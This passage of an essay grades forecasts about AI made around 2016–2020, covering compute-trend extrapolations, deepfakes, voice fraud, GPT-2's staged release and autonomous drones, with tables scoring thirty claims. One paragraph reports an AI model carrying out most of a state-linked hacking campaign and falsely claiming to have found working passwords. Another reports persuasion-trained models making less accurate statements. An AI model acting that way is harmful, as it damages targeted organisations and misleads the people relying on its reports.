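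Carey used a similar biological comparison in 2018. By a middling estimate, simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, and he calculated that the trend would reach this within 3.5 years. Grok 4 provided an early test in 2025, when its training used nearly 6 million. Carey had warned that the comparison depended on AI learning as efficiently as a child does, and Grok 4 did not. Roughly matching the brain's computation was evidently not enough to produce general AI.

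### Were the failures forgotten?

Branwen and Cotra are well known partly because their forecasts turned out well, so any assessment of extrapolating from computing power and model size must also include the forecasts that failed.

Some failed predictions are easy to find, such as Brockman's five-year forecast and Feldman's prediction of 100 trillion parameters. Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis also belongs here, because Tesla argued in 2019 that driving data from its growing fleet would teach its neural networks to drive. More data did improve the product, but learning to handle rare and difficult situations took far longer than Musk expected.

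The forecasts of Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, are a fairer test because he published them in advance and then scored them all. In April 2016 he projected the best program's average scores across several dozen Atari games, once with a straight line and once with an exponential curve. He admitted that a serious attempt would need error bars. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he reported a Brier score of 0.22 for a broader set of predictions, slightly better than chance.

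He did best on subjects he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers. He did worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a sense that a field was "hot". This is one person's judgement of his own work over one year, but it suggests that extrapolation helped a forecaster who was otherwise not much better than chance.

Another check is to use a list made before the outcomes were known. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included one in a research agenda for AI forecasting published in August 2020. Apart from surveys, they thought the most significant forecasts were perhaps extrapolations of the computation used for training, investment in large projects, and the efficiency of algorithms. They considered the most noteworthy example to be a 1995 forecast by the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly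 projected that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997.

The list gives mixed support to the method, which predicted rough direction respectably but exact rates poorly. The chess forecast was excellent, but it extended a curve of performance, so it didn't require guessing how the input would affect performance. OpenAI's computation trend was already failing when the list appeared, though its general direction held, as did the trend toward more efficient algorithms.

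Hardly any policy writing extrapolated from computing power and model size. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that little work existed on forecasting AI progress, and nobody seems to have counted how many policy texts used such extrapolations. The widely cited White House, Stanford, PwC and Brookings reports did not base their forecasts on them. Congress heard the argument from one witness, who had five minutes to speak. Foster took it seriously, but noted that the GAO's evidence came from a meeting of experts a year earlier.

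## Claims about misuse: fake video, generated text, cyber attacks and weapons

Forecasters who extrapolated computing power could predict that AI would become more capable, but not how people would use it. Writers on misuse started with something a laboratory had already demonstrated, such as a program that puts one person's face on another's body. They assumed it would get cheaper and better, and asked who would want to abuse it.

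This method produces two claims that need separate scores. The capability claim is that the technique will work outside the laboratory for people without special skills. The harm claim is that people will use it to do damage, which also requires that someone wants to use it, that it is better than the methods they already have, and that defenders fail to stop them.

### Twenty-six authors and a five-year horizon

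*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the most thorough attempt. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, a security company, OpenAI and elsewhere, and included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The paper considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years, so the period it covered ended in February 2023.

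Their best argument was about a trade-off that criminals face. A fraudster can send a crude email to a million people, or research one victim and write something convincing, but doesn't have time to research a million victims. A program that did the research and the writing would remove the trade-off. The authors made similar arguments about drones, since one person might direct many of them, and about surveillance, since a state can record far more than its officials can watch.

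Their predictions are hard to score. They wrote that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", and most of their expectations assumed that nobody would build adequate defences. But they wrote "we expect" often enough that some of their claims can be graded.

| Expectation in 2018 | Could AI do it by February 2023? | Harm since then |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate a real person's voice to deceive someone | Yes | Common in fraud |
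| Write personalised fraudulent messages in bulk | Yes, but only just | Common, though AI's share is hard to measure |
| Hack with little human help | Only in contests and research | A documented campaign in 2025 |
| Make realistic fake videos of politicians | Yes, for well-filmed people | Frequent, but with no proven effect on a result |
| Sift surveillance data cheaply | Yes | Several governments do it routinely |
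| Direct armed drones or robots | In part | Armies use some autonomy; no known terrorist case |
| Crash driverless cars with misleading images | In research | No known case |

The surveillance forecast attracted less attention than the one about fake videos but was more accurate. Martin Beraja and colleagues later found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced further unrest.

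Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based cyberattack when they wrote. They cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected one within 12 months. No confirmed case appeared in that time, although Brundage and colleagues had pointed out that AI attacks are hard to tell from ordinary automation. In 2019 criminals took $243,000 from a British energy company by imitating an executive's voice, apparently with AI.

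Attacks run mostly by AI took longer to appear. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work and a few intrusions succeeding. Claude also claimed to have found passwords that turned out not to work. This was almost three years after the horizon ended, so the verdict is "too fast", but only mildly, because the paper had said that software might not outperform human hackers "for some time".

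Their physical scenarios have fared worst. In one, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb kills a finance minister, and nothing like that has happened. They had noted elsewhere that much of robotics had changed far less than the rest of AI over the previous decade, which was a good reason to expect such attacks later than the others.

### A bet over cocktails

Fake video was the most discussed of these threats in Washington. The word *deepfake* comes from the pseudonym of someone who, in late 2017, put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Many deepfakes came from a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that improve by competing with each other. One produces fakes, and the other tries to tell them from real examples.

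The American law professors Chesney and Citron wrote the most influential warnings. In *Deep Fakes* (2018), they argued that the technology would spread despite any effort to contain it, because making a deepfake mostly requires knowledge, which academics and companies have reasons to share, rather than scarce materials such as the plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Their policy brief *Disinformation on Steroids* warned that a clip of a candidate "uttering despicable things" a day before an election "could control the outcome". Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War*, was calmer. It called a well-timed forgery perhaps the most acute threat, but added that deepfakes "will not necessarily be disastrous".

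Commentators were right that deepfake technology would spread. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* describes an experiment which found that people can no longer reliably distinguish real images, audio and video from fakes made with publicly available tools. The commentators' claim about elections can't be scored, because they said only what "could" happen, which is compatible with any outcome.

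IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018) reported that some researchers had bet drinks on whether, by the end of 2018, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before being debunked. Unlike most policy writing on the subject, the bet had an event, a threshold and a deadline, which made it a much better forecast.

The "no" side won. The video that came closest to winning for the other side was a fake speech by Barack Obama, which had more than 4.8 million views between April and September, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018). But Obama wasn't a candidate, and Kingston, Phillips and Yang (2018) note that its makers, BuzzFeed and the actor Jordan Peele, revealed the trick in the video. It showed that the capability existed, but it didn't deceive anyone who watched to the end.

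Deepfakes did not alter that November's midterm elections either, as InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* reported. People argued about a misleading clip of the journalist Jim Acosta, but somebody had simply sped up part of it. The following June, Valley News reported that a video of Nancy Pelosi, crudely altered to make her speech sound slurred, had passed three million views, while AI-made videos had not yet caused a political scandal in the United States.

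Later warnings concerned the 2020 US election. Experts quoted in GigaLaw's *Deepfake Videos Pose Threat to 2020 Election, Security Researchers Warn* thought deepfakes would probably pose a grave threat unless the media adopted strict policies. According to Motionographer, John Villasenor of Brookings expected deepfakes to be "a feature of the 2020 elections in some way", a prediction so broad that it was unlikely to be wrong. CNET's *Deepfakes’ biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn’t what you’d think* reported that experts doubted, correctly, that a deepfake of a candidate would disrupt the vote.

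### Hwang's reasons for doubt

Tim Hwang, who worked on AI ethics at Harvard and MIT, had asked in the article about the bet, "why haven't we seen it yet?" Hwang (2020), in *Deepfakes*, a report for NATO's strategic communications centre, gave three answers:

- Cheap edits already worked, so propagandists had little reason to pay for experts and hardware. One team had used eight processors, each costing several thousand dollars, to make state-of-the-art fakes.
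- A popular tool leaves many examples of its output online. Researchers can train a detector on them, so the commonest fakes should become the easiest to catch.
- The software knew what a politician looked like but not what would be believable for one to say. It would need human scriptwriters "for the foreseeable future".

Two months later, in a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hwang concluded that defenders could keep crude deepfakes "largely at bay". He thought tailor-made fakes from sophisticated groups were the greater danger, though even those groups would have to worry about being identified.

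His overall conclusion, that the danger to politics was narrower than people feared, has held up well, and so has his point about cheap edits, but his other two reasons have not. Within three years ChatGPT could write a passable speech for almost any politician. Detection was already unreliable in June 2020, when Kahn (2020) reported in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* that the winning program was right only 65% of the time.

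A platform could not take down videos based on a program that is only about 65 percent accurate. If one video in a thousand is fake, and the program is equally accurate on real and fake ones, it would flag about 350 of every thousand videos, nearly all of them real, and would still miss about a third of the fakes.

Hwang also expected the wrong culprits. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had commissioned the recording from a magician, who said he was paid $150.

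### From Slovakia to the 2026 midterms

The scenario Chesney and Citron feared, or something very close to it, eventually happened. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. His party lost the election.

Nobody knows whether the clip affected the result. The polls had been close, and Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who studied the case, argued that commentators had overstated the fake's effect. Chesney and Citron thought that a French ban on election coverage just before the vote had helped to blunt a leak against Emmanuel Macron in 2017. But a similar ban in Slovakia made the fake harder to rebut, which complicates the advice that people drew from the French case.

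The Republic of Agora (2024) lists other political uses, including an alleged pornographic deepfake that led an opposition candidate to leave a presidential race, and artificial newsreaders that praised Venezuela's economy.

About half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024, so that year was a good test. The Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI-made disinformation across the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected. Half had no deceptive purpose, and the makers of the others could have produced similar content cheaply without AI. The News Literacy Project catalogued about a thousand false claims about the American election and found that generative AI played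 a part in 6% of them.

These counts share a weakness because researchers can find a viral public post far more easily than a voice message in a private group. They also measure the amount of fake material, not how many people it persuaded. Still, deepfakes numerous enough to swamp an election should have been hard to miss.

Nieman Lab, citing the journalism institute Poynter, reported that campaigns and their allies had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads for the American midterms of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That ratio implies spending of only about $60,000 in 2024, so almost any serious use in 2026 would have produced a very large multiple. The ads ranged from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70%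 of which carried no disclosure.

The two elections can't be compared exactly, because ad spending and counts of viral posts measure different things. Still, the warnings of 2018 were mostly about foreign agents, insurgents and anonymous hoaxers, while much of the AI video in 2026 came from American political groups that paid to show it. It is too early to know how the ads affected voters.

Chesney and Citron also predicted a "liar's dividend", meaning that once people know about deepfakes, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Claiming that a scandal was misinformation helped politicians when it was reported in text, but not when there was video. The experiments took place before most people had seen convincing AI video, so the result may not last.

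### Fraud and private victims

Deepfakes harmed private individuals long before they had any visible effect on an election. In 2019 the Amsterdam company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and almost all of those were made without the consent of the women in them. Chesney and Citron had written about such harm at length, but policymakers were more interested in elections.

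Criminals later used fake video for fraud. In June 2024, a livestream in which a fake Elon Musk promised to double viewers' cryptocurrency took more than $50,000 in two hours, according to DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that a South Korean woman lost about the same amount to a fake Musk who told her over video calls that he loved her. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with fake colleagues. Brundage and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as another person in a video chat, and criminals did something very similar about six years later.

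Fraud came first because a fraudster needs only one person to believe a fake for an hour, preferably without talking to anyone else. A fake meant to swing an election has to convince thousands of people while journalists and political opponents try to expose it.

### GPT-2 in instalments

OpenAI applied the same kind of reasoning to its own work. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It first released a version about a twelfth of the full size, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November.

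Many researchers thought this was hype. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues", and others complained that nobody could check how dangerous the model was without access to it. Hwang cited the decision in a footnote as an example of people implying that the threat was broader than it was.

The critics were right about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's articles out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the smaller version released in August scored 6.72, so holding back the largest model gave the public very little protection.

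OpenAI was right about where the technology was heading. In an experiment by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, 24% of Americans who had read no article agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 47% of those who read a real propaganda article and 44% of those who read one by GPT-3. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues later had nearly 77,000 British people discuss politics with 19 language models, and found that extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive. It also made the models' statements less accurate.

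Brundage and colleagues expected AI propaganda to be dangerous in large part because it could be precisely targeted. Hackenburg's team found that tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, whether or not they were true.

Finding an audience for disinformation is much harder than persuading a volunteer. Hwang said in 2020 that the "killer app for deepfake disinformation is yet to arrive" and that Russia's Internet Research Agency already achieved a lot with cheap labour (quoted in ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact*). A later CSET report, quoted by OODA Loop, described AI in disinformation campaigns as "not only plausible but already underway". These claims could both be true. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert campaigns, linked to Russia, China,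 Iran and an Israeli company, that had used its models to write posts and comments. None had gained a meaningful audience by doing so.

Hwang made one of the better predictions about text. He warned that a focus on video might distract people from "swarms of false identities" that could chat believably with real users. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum over several months, under invented identities that included a trauma counsellor. Hardly any of the forum's members had noticed before they were told, and they were furious when they found out.

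### Weapons that choose their targets

In 2015 the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and thousands of others signed an open letter that said autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". They meant weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as small armed drones that search for people fitting a description. Russell repeated the warning in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of tiny drones kill students and politicians.

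Paul Scharre, a former soldier who co-wrote the 2018 report, agreed that the technology was feasible but rejected the film's conclusion. He argued that governments were not mass-producing such drones for terrorists to steal, and that people would develop defences. Russell and his colleagues replied that he was assuming defences that nobody had shown to work.

The letter's claim about capability was right. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone the year before, and that it could attack without a data link to its operator. But the panel did not establish that a drone there had chosen its own target or killed anyone.

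The evidence from Ukraine is much better, but it concerns a weaker form of autonomy. A pilot typically picks the target, so most of these drones don't meet the letter's definition of an autonomous weapon. Software then steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the connection. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. She also found that fully autonomous fighting was still a goal.

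The signatories expected much worse. They wrote that it was only a matter of time before such weapons reached the black market and terrorists, and that they would be ideal for assassinations and for killing members of one ethnic group. Armed groups and drug cartels use drones, but in nearly all known cases a human pilot flies them. The forecast has no deadline, so it remains open.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

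People whose warnings did not come true can argue that the warnings worked. Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, made a version of this argument in 2020. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, a reply to the sceptics, quotes him as saying that deepfakes were the "dog that never barked" because the public had heard so much about them that they could no longer shock anyone.

The reply that a warning prevented the harm is sometimes correct, but it could excuse any failed warning. A grader should therefore check who acted on the warning, what they did, and whether the harm appeared where nobody took such action. The reply does not hold for GPT-2, because two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released it, and no wave of misuse followed either release.

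For deepfakes the evidence is mixed. Brundage and colleagues thought that Reddit's early crackdown had slowed the spread of face-swapping tools, at least among less skilled users. But Hwang noted two years later that open-source successors had replaced the best-known tool. The Biden calls support the defence better. Within three weeks, American regulators declared AI voices in unsolicited robocalls illegal, and they later fined the consultant $6 million. Years of discussion probably helped them act so quickly.

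Hwang had counted on platforms to find and remove fakes, but Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme and relax some of its moderation, as Indicator reports. If the platforms' efforts kept deepfakes from doing more damage in 2024, studies of the 2026 midterms should find much more damage. If they don't, the more likely explanation is Hwang's first, that a deepfake adds little to what a propagandist can already do with a misleading caption.

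Prevention is the least convincing explanation in the case of autonomous weapons. The massacres depicted in *Slaughterbots* have not happened, but a ban can't be the reason. Governments began discussing limits at the United Nations in 2014, and they had still not agreed on a binding treaty when the drones appeared in Libya or when software began steering them in Ukraine.

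## Which sources and which reasoning did best

Writers on misuse expected voice fraud by 2023, and it had appeared by then. Anthony Foxx, the US transportation secretary, was badly wrong in expecting driverless cars everywhere by 2021. Their different reasoning may explain the results, but voice fraud may also be easier to forecast than driverless cars, and some claims come true mainly because they are vague. A larger set of claims makes it possible to compare these explanations.

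### Thirty claims side by side

The table below sorts thirty claims from 2016 to 2020 by the reasoning behind them:

- *Expert opinion*: specialists judged what would happen, or when.
- *Current limits*: the writer inferred what AI would not do from what it could not do yet.
- *Technologist's date*: the deadline came from people in the industry or the research field, or from the press that covers them.
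- *Task list*: the writer broke work into tasks or skills.
- *Trend*: the writer reasoned from measured growth in computing power or model size.
- *Existing technique*: something already worked and would improve or spread.
- *Named obstacle*: the writer identified a particular thing that would hold progress back.

A question mark means that another careful grader could disagree with the verdict. The last column scores the stated reason separately from the conclusion.

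| Claim | Source | Year | Kind of source | Reasoning | Conclusion | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI very unlikely by 2036 | National Science and Technology Council | 2016 | Government | Expert opinion | Open | Partly sound |
| Narrow AI won't widen into general AI | National Science and Technology Council | 2016 | Government | Current limits | Too slow? | Wrong |
| Driverless cars will eventually be safer than people | National Science and Technology Council | 2016 | Government | Expert opinion | Right | Sound |
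| Automation affects drivers before housecleaners | White House economists | 2016 | Government | Task list | Right | Sound |
| Low-paid jobs face the most pressure | White House economists | 2016 | Government | Task list | Open | Wrong |
| Autonomous cars everywhere by 2021 | Foxx | 2016 | Government | Technologist's date | Too fast? | None given |
| AI takes US jobs in 50 to 100 years | Mnuchin | 2017 | Government | Current limits | Too slow? | Wrong |
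| Self-driving cars widely adopted by 2020 | Stanford panel | 2016 | Panel or survey | Technologist's date | Too fast | Wrong |
| Home robots stay limited to narrow uses | Stanford panel | 2016 | Panel or survey | Named obstacle | Right | Sound |
| About 18 of 28 tasks feasible by 2026 | AI researchers' survey | 2016 | Panel or survey | Expert opinion | Right? | None given |
| AI matches top Putnam entrants around 2051 | AI researchers' survey | 2016 | Panel or survey | Expert opinion | Too slow | None given |
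| Robots fold laundry well around 2021 | AI researchers' survey | 2016 | Panel or survey | Expert opinion | Too fast | None given |
| 10 million partly self-driving cars by 2020 | Business Insider | 2016 | Analyst | Existing technique | Right | None given |
| AI understands language around 2055 | McKinsey | 2017 | Analyst | Task list | Too slow | None given |
| Better-paid workers most exposed to AI | Brookings | 2019 | Analyst | Task list | Right? | Partly sound |
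| Political deepfakes less dangerous than feared | Hwang | 2020 | Analyst | Named obstacle | Right? | Partly sound |
| A million robotaxis in 2020 | Musk | 2019 | Company | Technologist's date | Too fast | Partly sound |
| Training computation keeps its growth rate to 2023 | Brockman | 2018 | Company | Trend | Too fast | Partly sound |
| Deep learning beats radiologists in 5 to 10 years | Hinton | 2016 | Researcher | Technologist's date | Too fast? | Partly sound |
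| Deep learning may be approaching a wall | Marcus | 2018 | Researcher | Current limits | Too slow | Wrong |
| Deep learning is hard to make dependable | Marcus | 2018 | Researcher | Current limits | Right? | Sound |
| No door-to-door driverless taxis before 2032 | Brooks | 2018 | Researcher | Named obstacle | Too slow? | Partly sound |
| Driverless taxis not in 50 big US cities before 2028 | Brooks | 2018 | Researcher | Named obstacle | Open | Sound |
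| Computation trend ends within 10 years | Carey | 2018 | Researcher | Trend | Right | Wrong |
| AI progress will soon slow | Garfinkel | 2018 | Researcher | Trend | Too slow | Partly sound |
| Larger successors to GPT-3 far more capable | Branwen | 2020 | Researcher | Trend | Right | Sound |
| Transformative AI around 2050 | Cotra | 2020 | Researcher | Trend | Open | Partly sound |
| Criminals imitate voices by 2023 | Brundage and colleagues | 2018 | Researcher | Existing technique | Right | Sound |
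| AI hacks with little human help by 2023 | Brundage and colleagues | 2018 | Researcher | Existing technique | Too fast | Partly sound |
| Deepfake tools spread despite controls | Chesney and Citron | 2018 | Researcher | Existing technique | Right | Sound |

The sample is small and hand-picked. Most of the claims are well known or illustrate a kind of argument, and several sources appear more than once. Claims too vague to score are left out.

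Of the 26 settled claims, 12 were right, 7 predicted faster progress than occurred, and 7 predicted slower progress. The last column in each of the next two tables leaves out the open claims and the nine doubtful verdicts.

| Kind of source | Right | Too fast | Too slow | Open | Right, firm verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Panel or survey | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
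| Analyst (think tank, consultancy or press) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Company | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Researcher | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 of 7 |

| Reasoning | Right | Too fast | Too slow | Open | Right, firm verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing technique | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| Named obstacle | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Task list | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Expert opinion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
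| Trend | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Current limits | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Technologist's date | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

The kind of source is a poor guide to accuracy, because governments and analysts swap places in the ranking when the doubtful verdicts are excluded. Governments go from two right out of five to two out of two, and analysts drop from three out of four to one out of two.

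The ranking by type of reasoning changes less, but it rests on very few claims. The widest gap is between claims based on existing techniques, where three out of four were right, and claims based on technologists' dates, where none out of four were. If the three correct claims had been distributed at random among the eight, all three would have fallen in the first group one time in 14. With 21 pairs of groups to compare, a gap this wide could have arisen by chance.

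The direction of the errors is more striking. All four technologists' dates were too fast, and all three wrong predictions based on the limits of AI at the time were too slow. If the seven "too fast" verdicts were spread at random among the 14 misses, this split would occur about once in a hundred tries. But nobody specified that test in advance, and only three of the seven misses in these two groups remain if the doubtful verdicts are excluded.

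All seven settled claims with a sound reason were right, but this is less impressive than it looks, because flaws in an argument are easier to see once you know the forecast failed. Carey's forecast is a useful exception, because the computation trend did end, but mostly not for the reason he gave.

### Wording, horizon and field

Vague wording explains the successes better than any kind of reasoning. Claims without a firm deadline were right in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 4 of 15 for claims with one. If we count only the firm verdicts, the figures are 5 of 7 and 3 of 10.

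This weakens the case for forecasts that name an obstacle, since both of the correct ones had no firm deadline. Forecasts about existing techniques hold up better, since two of the three with a deadline were right. Arguments from current limits look worse, because they account for two of the three claims that failed even without a firm deadline.

The length of the horizon seems to explain even more, but this is largely a result of counting in 2026. Of the settled claims with deadlines, the 11 that looked ten years ahead or less were either right or too fast, and the four that looked further ahead were all too slow. The deadlines of those four have not yet passed, so only an event that came early could have settled them.

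Claims about cars and robots were right about as often as the others (4 of 9, compared with 8 of 17), but the errors again differed in direction. Four of the five wrong claims about cars and robots predicted faster progress than occurred, while six of the nine other wrong claims predicted slower progress. This overlaps with the pattern for reasoning, since most of the technologists' dates were about cars and most of the arguments from current limits were about software.

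Comparing forecasts within a single source helps to separate the two explanations. The AI researchers answered the same survey questions about every task, but they expected progress too late in mathematics and too early in laundry, so the field matters even when the method stays the same. The Stanford panel made two forecasts about machines in the physical world, and the one that named an obstacle did better than the one that took its date from someone else.

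Six of the 11 claims about deployment, adoption or harm were right, compared with 6 of the 15 about capability, counting forecasts of training computation as capability claims. Reclassifying one or two claims would remove the difference.

### Earlier reviews of technology forecasts

The National Science and Technology Council's warning that long-range forecasts were rarely better than coin flips came from a 2012 review. Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, wrote the review for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins's team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. The team found that forecasts were generally better than uninformed guesses and that short-range forecasts did best.

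A forecaster in these reviews can be wrong in most cases and still do better than chance, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. The reviews count a prediction as successful only if the event happens within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 prediction that a machine would exist in 2010 succeeds only if the machine appears between 2004 and 2016. A random guess would hit such a window much less than half the time.

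*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) assessed forecasts for at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to spacecraft. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that, compared with an estimated 21% for a random guess. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Those that extended numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 17%.

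The apparently strong support for trends over experts may reflect differences between a few documents more than differences between the methods. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and the trend forecasts came from three documents, whose success rates ranged from 20% to 68%.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* is even more critical of the review, although Open Philanthropy commissioned it. It calls the estimate for random guessing unconvincing and advises against drawing major conclusions from the results. It also objects that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which produced some odd verdicts.

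An earlier study by the same group, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), is more directly relevant to the thirty AI claims. It tested nine attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation but succeeded about as often as others, which is consistent with the weak result for source type above. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The AI researchers of 2016 don't fit this pattern neatly, since they were better at predicting how many tasks AI would master than which ones.

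Some reviews give much higher scores. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 forecasts for 2020 taken from writing of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army graded the forecasts, and the average accuracy was 0.76 out of 1. Kott and Perconti report that the study by Fye and colleagues found a success rate of only 14% for forecasts of 11 years or more.

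Much of this gap comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if a tested system existed by 2020, no matter how early it had appeared, and gave partial credit for near misses. They did not require armies to have adopted the system, because armies often wait for an actual military need before fielding new technology.

Kott and Perconti also point out a serious gap in their own method, which scores the technologies that people forecast but leaves out those that nobody saw coming. The table of AI claims has the same weakness, because it has no rows for omissions. Perhaps the largest failure of the policy reports of 2016 was that they did not describe the possibility that one program could translate, write code and prove theorems.

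The older reviews also found that information technology was easier to forecast. Kott and Perconti give forecasts about it an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for technologies with mainly physical effects. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright examined a hundred forecasts from 1967 and judged about 80% of those on computers and communication correct, but no more than half in any other field. Albright suggested that steady improvements in the cost and power of computers had made these two areas easier to forecast. Forecasters in 2018 could see a similar trend in computation, but they could not infer from it which abilities larger models would gain.

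### Dates for AI and the judgement of experts

The National Science and Technology Council also wrote that most of 95 dated predictions from 1950 to 2012 had put general AI "in the next 20 years". It cited *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014). *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) contains the underlying analysis and selected the 95 from a database of 257 predictions about AI.

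Armstrong and Sotala mainly measured how far in the future the predicted dates for general AI were and how much the predictions disagreed. They could not check most of the predictions against an outcome, because general AI had not arrived. Many of the predictions must be wrong, since they contradict each other, but the results do not show whether the experts as a group predicted dates that were too early or too late.

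Predictions of strong AI most often gave dates 15 to 25 years ahead, but these were not a majority. When Armstrong later went back to the data, he found that 36% of all the predictions, and only 27% of those by mainstream AI researchers, were 10 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports these figures and also corrects a better-known result.

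Armstrong and Sotala now agree that they misread a spreadsheet column when they reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. The column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Several people, including Rodney Brooks, were counted on both sides of the comparison. Once AI Impacts sorted people by occupation, the groups looked fairly different, and researchers who specialised in general AI were the most optimistic.

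The predictions are also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) adds that optimists are more likely to enter the field and that early dates are more likely to be published. It estimates that selecting an optimistic group can make the median predicted date about two decades earlier.

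Philip Tetlock's research on expert judgement is better designed, but it covers politics and economics. In the studies behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, each question had a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Tetlock therefore knew what a random guess would score, which Mullins could only estimate.

Open Philanthropy checked the figures in Tetlock's book and found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance over longer horizons. The decline was smaller than people imply when they cite the book as proof that experts can't see more than five years ahead. Most of the "long-term" forecasts covered three to five years, and very few ten-year ones had come due. Tetlock's later tournament is even less informative about long horizons, because most of its questions closed within six months. A year before a question closed,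 ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance, while the best ones did substantially better.

Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many ideas forecast better than those who applied one big theory to every question, and that this mattered more than their credentials. His finding is consistent with considering a commentator's reasoning before their job title, although his studies did not ask for forecasts of AI capabilities.

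### Forecasts for one year ahead

Short-range forecasts should be easier than long ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2018 Predictions For 2023* (2023) reports that predicting five years ahead felt fifty times harder than predicting one, because few new trends can emerge in a year.

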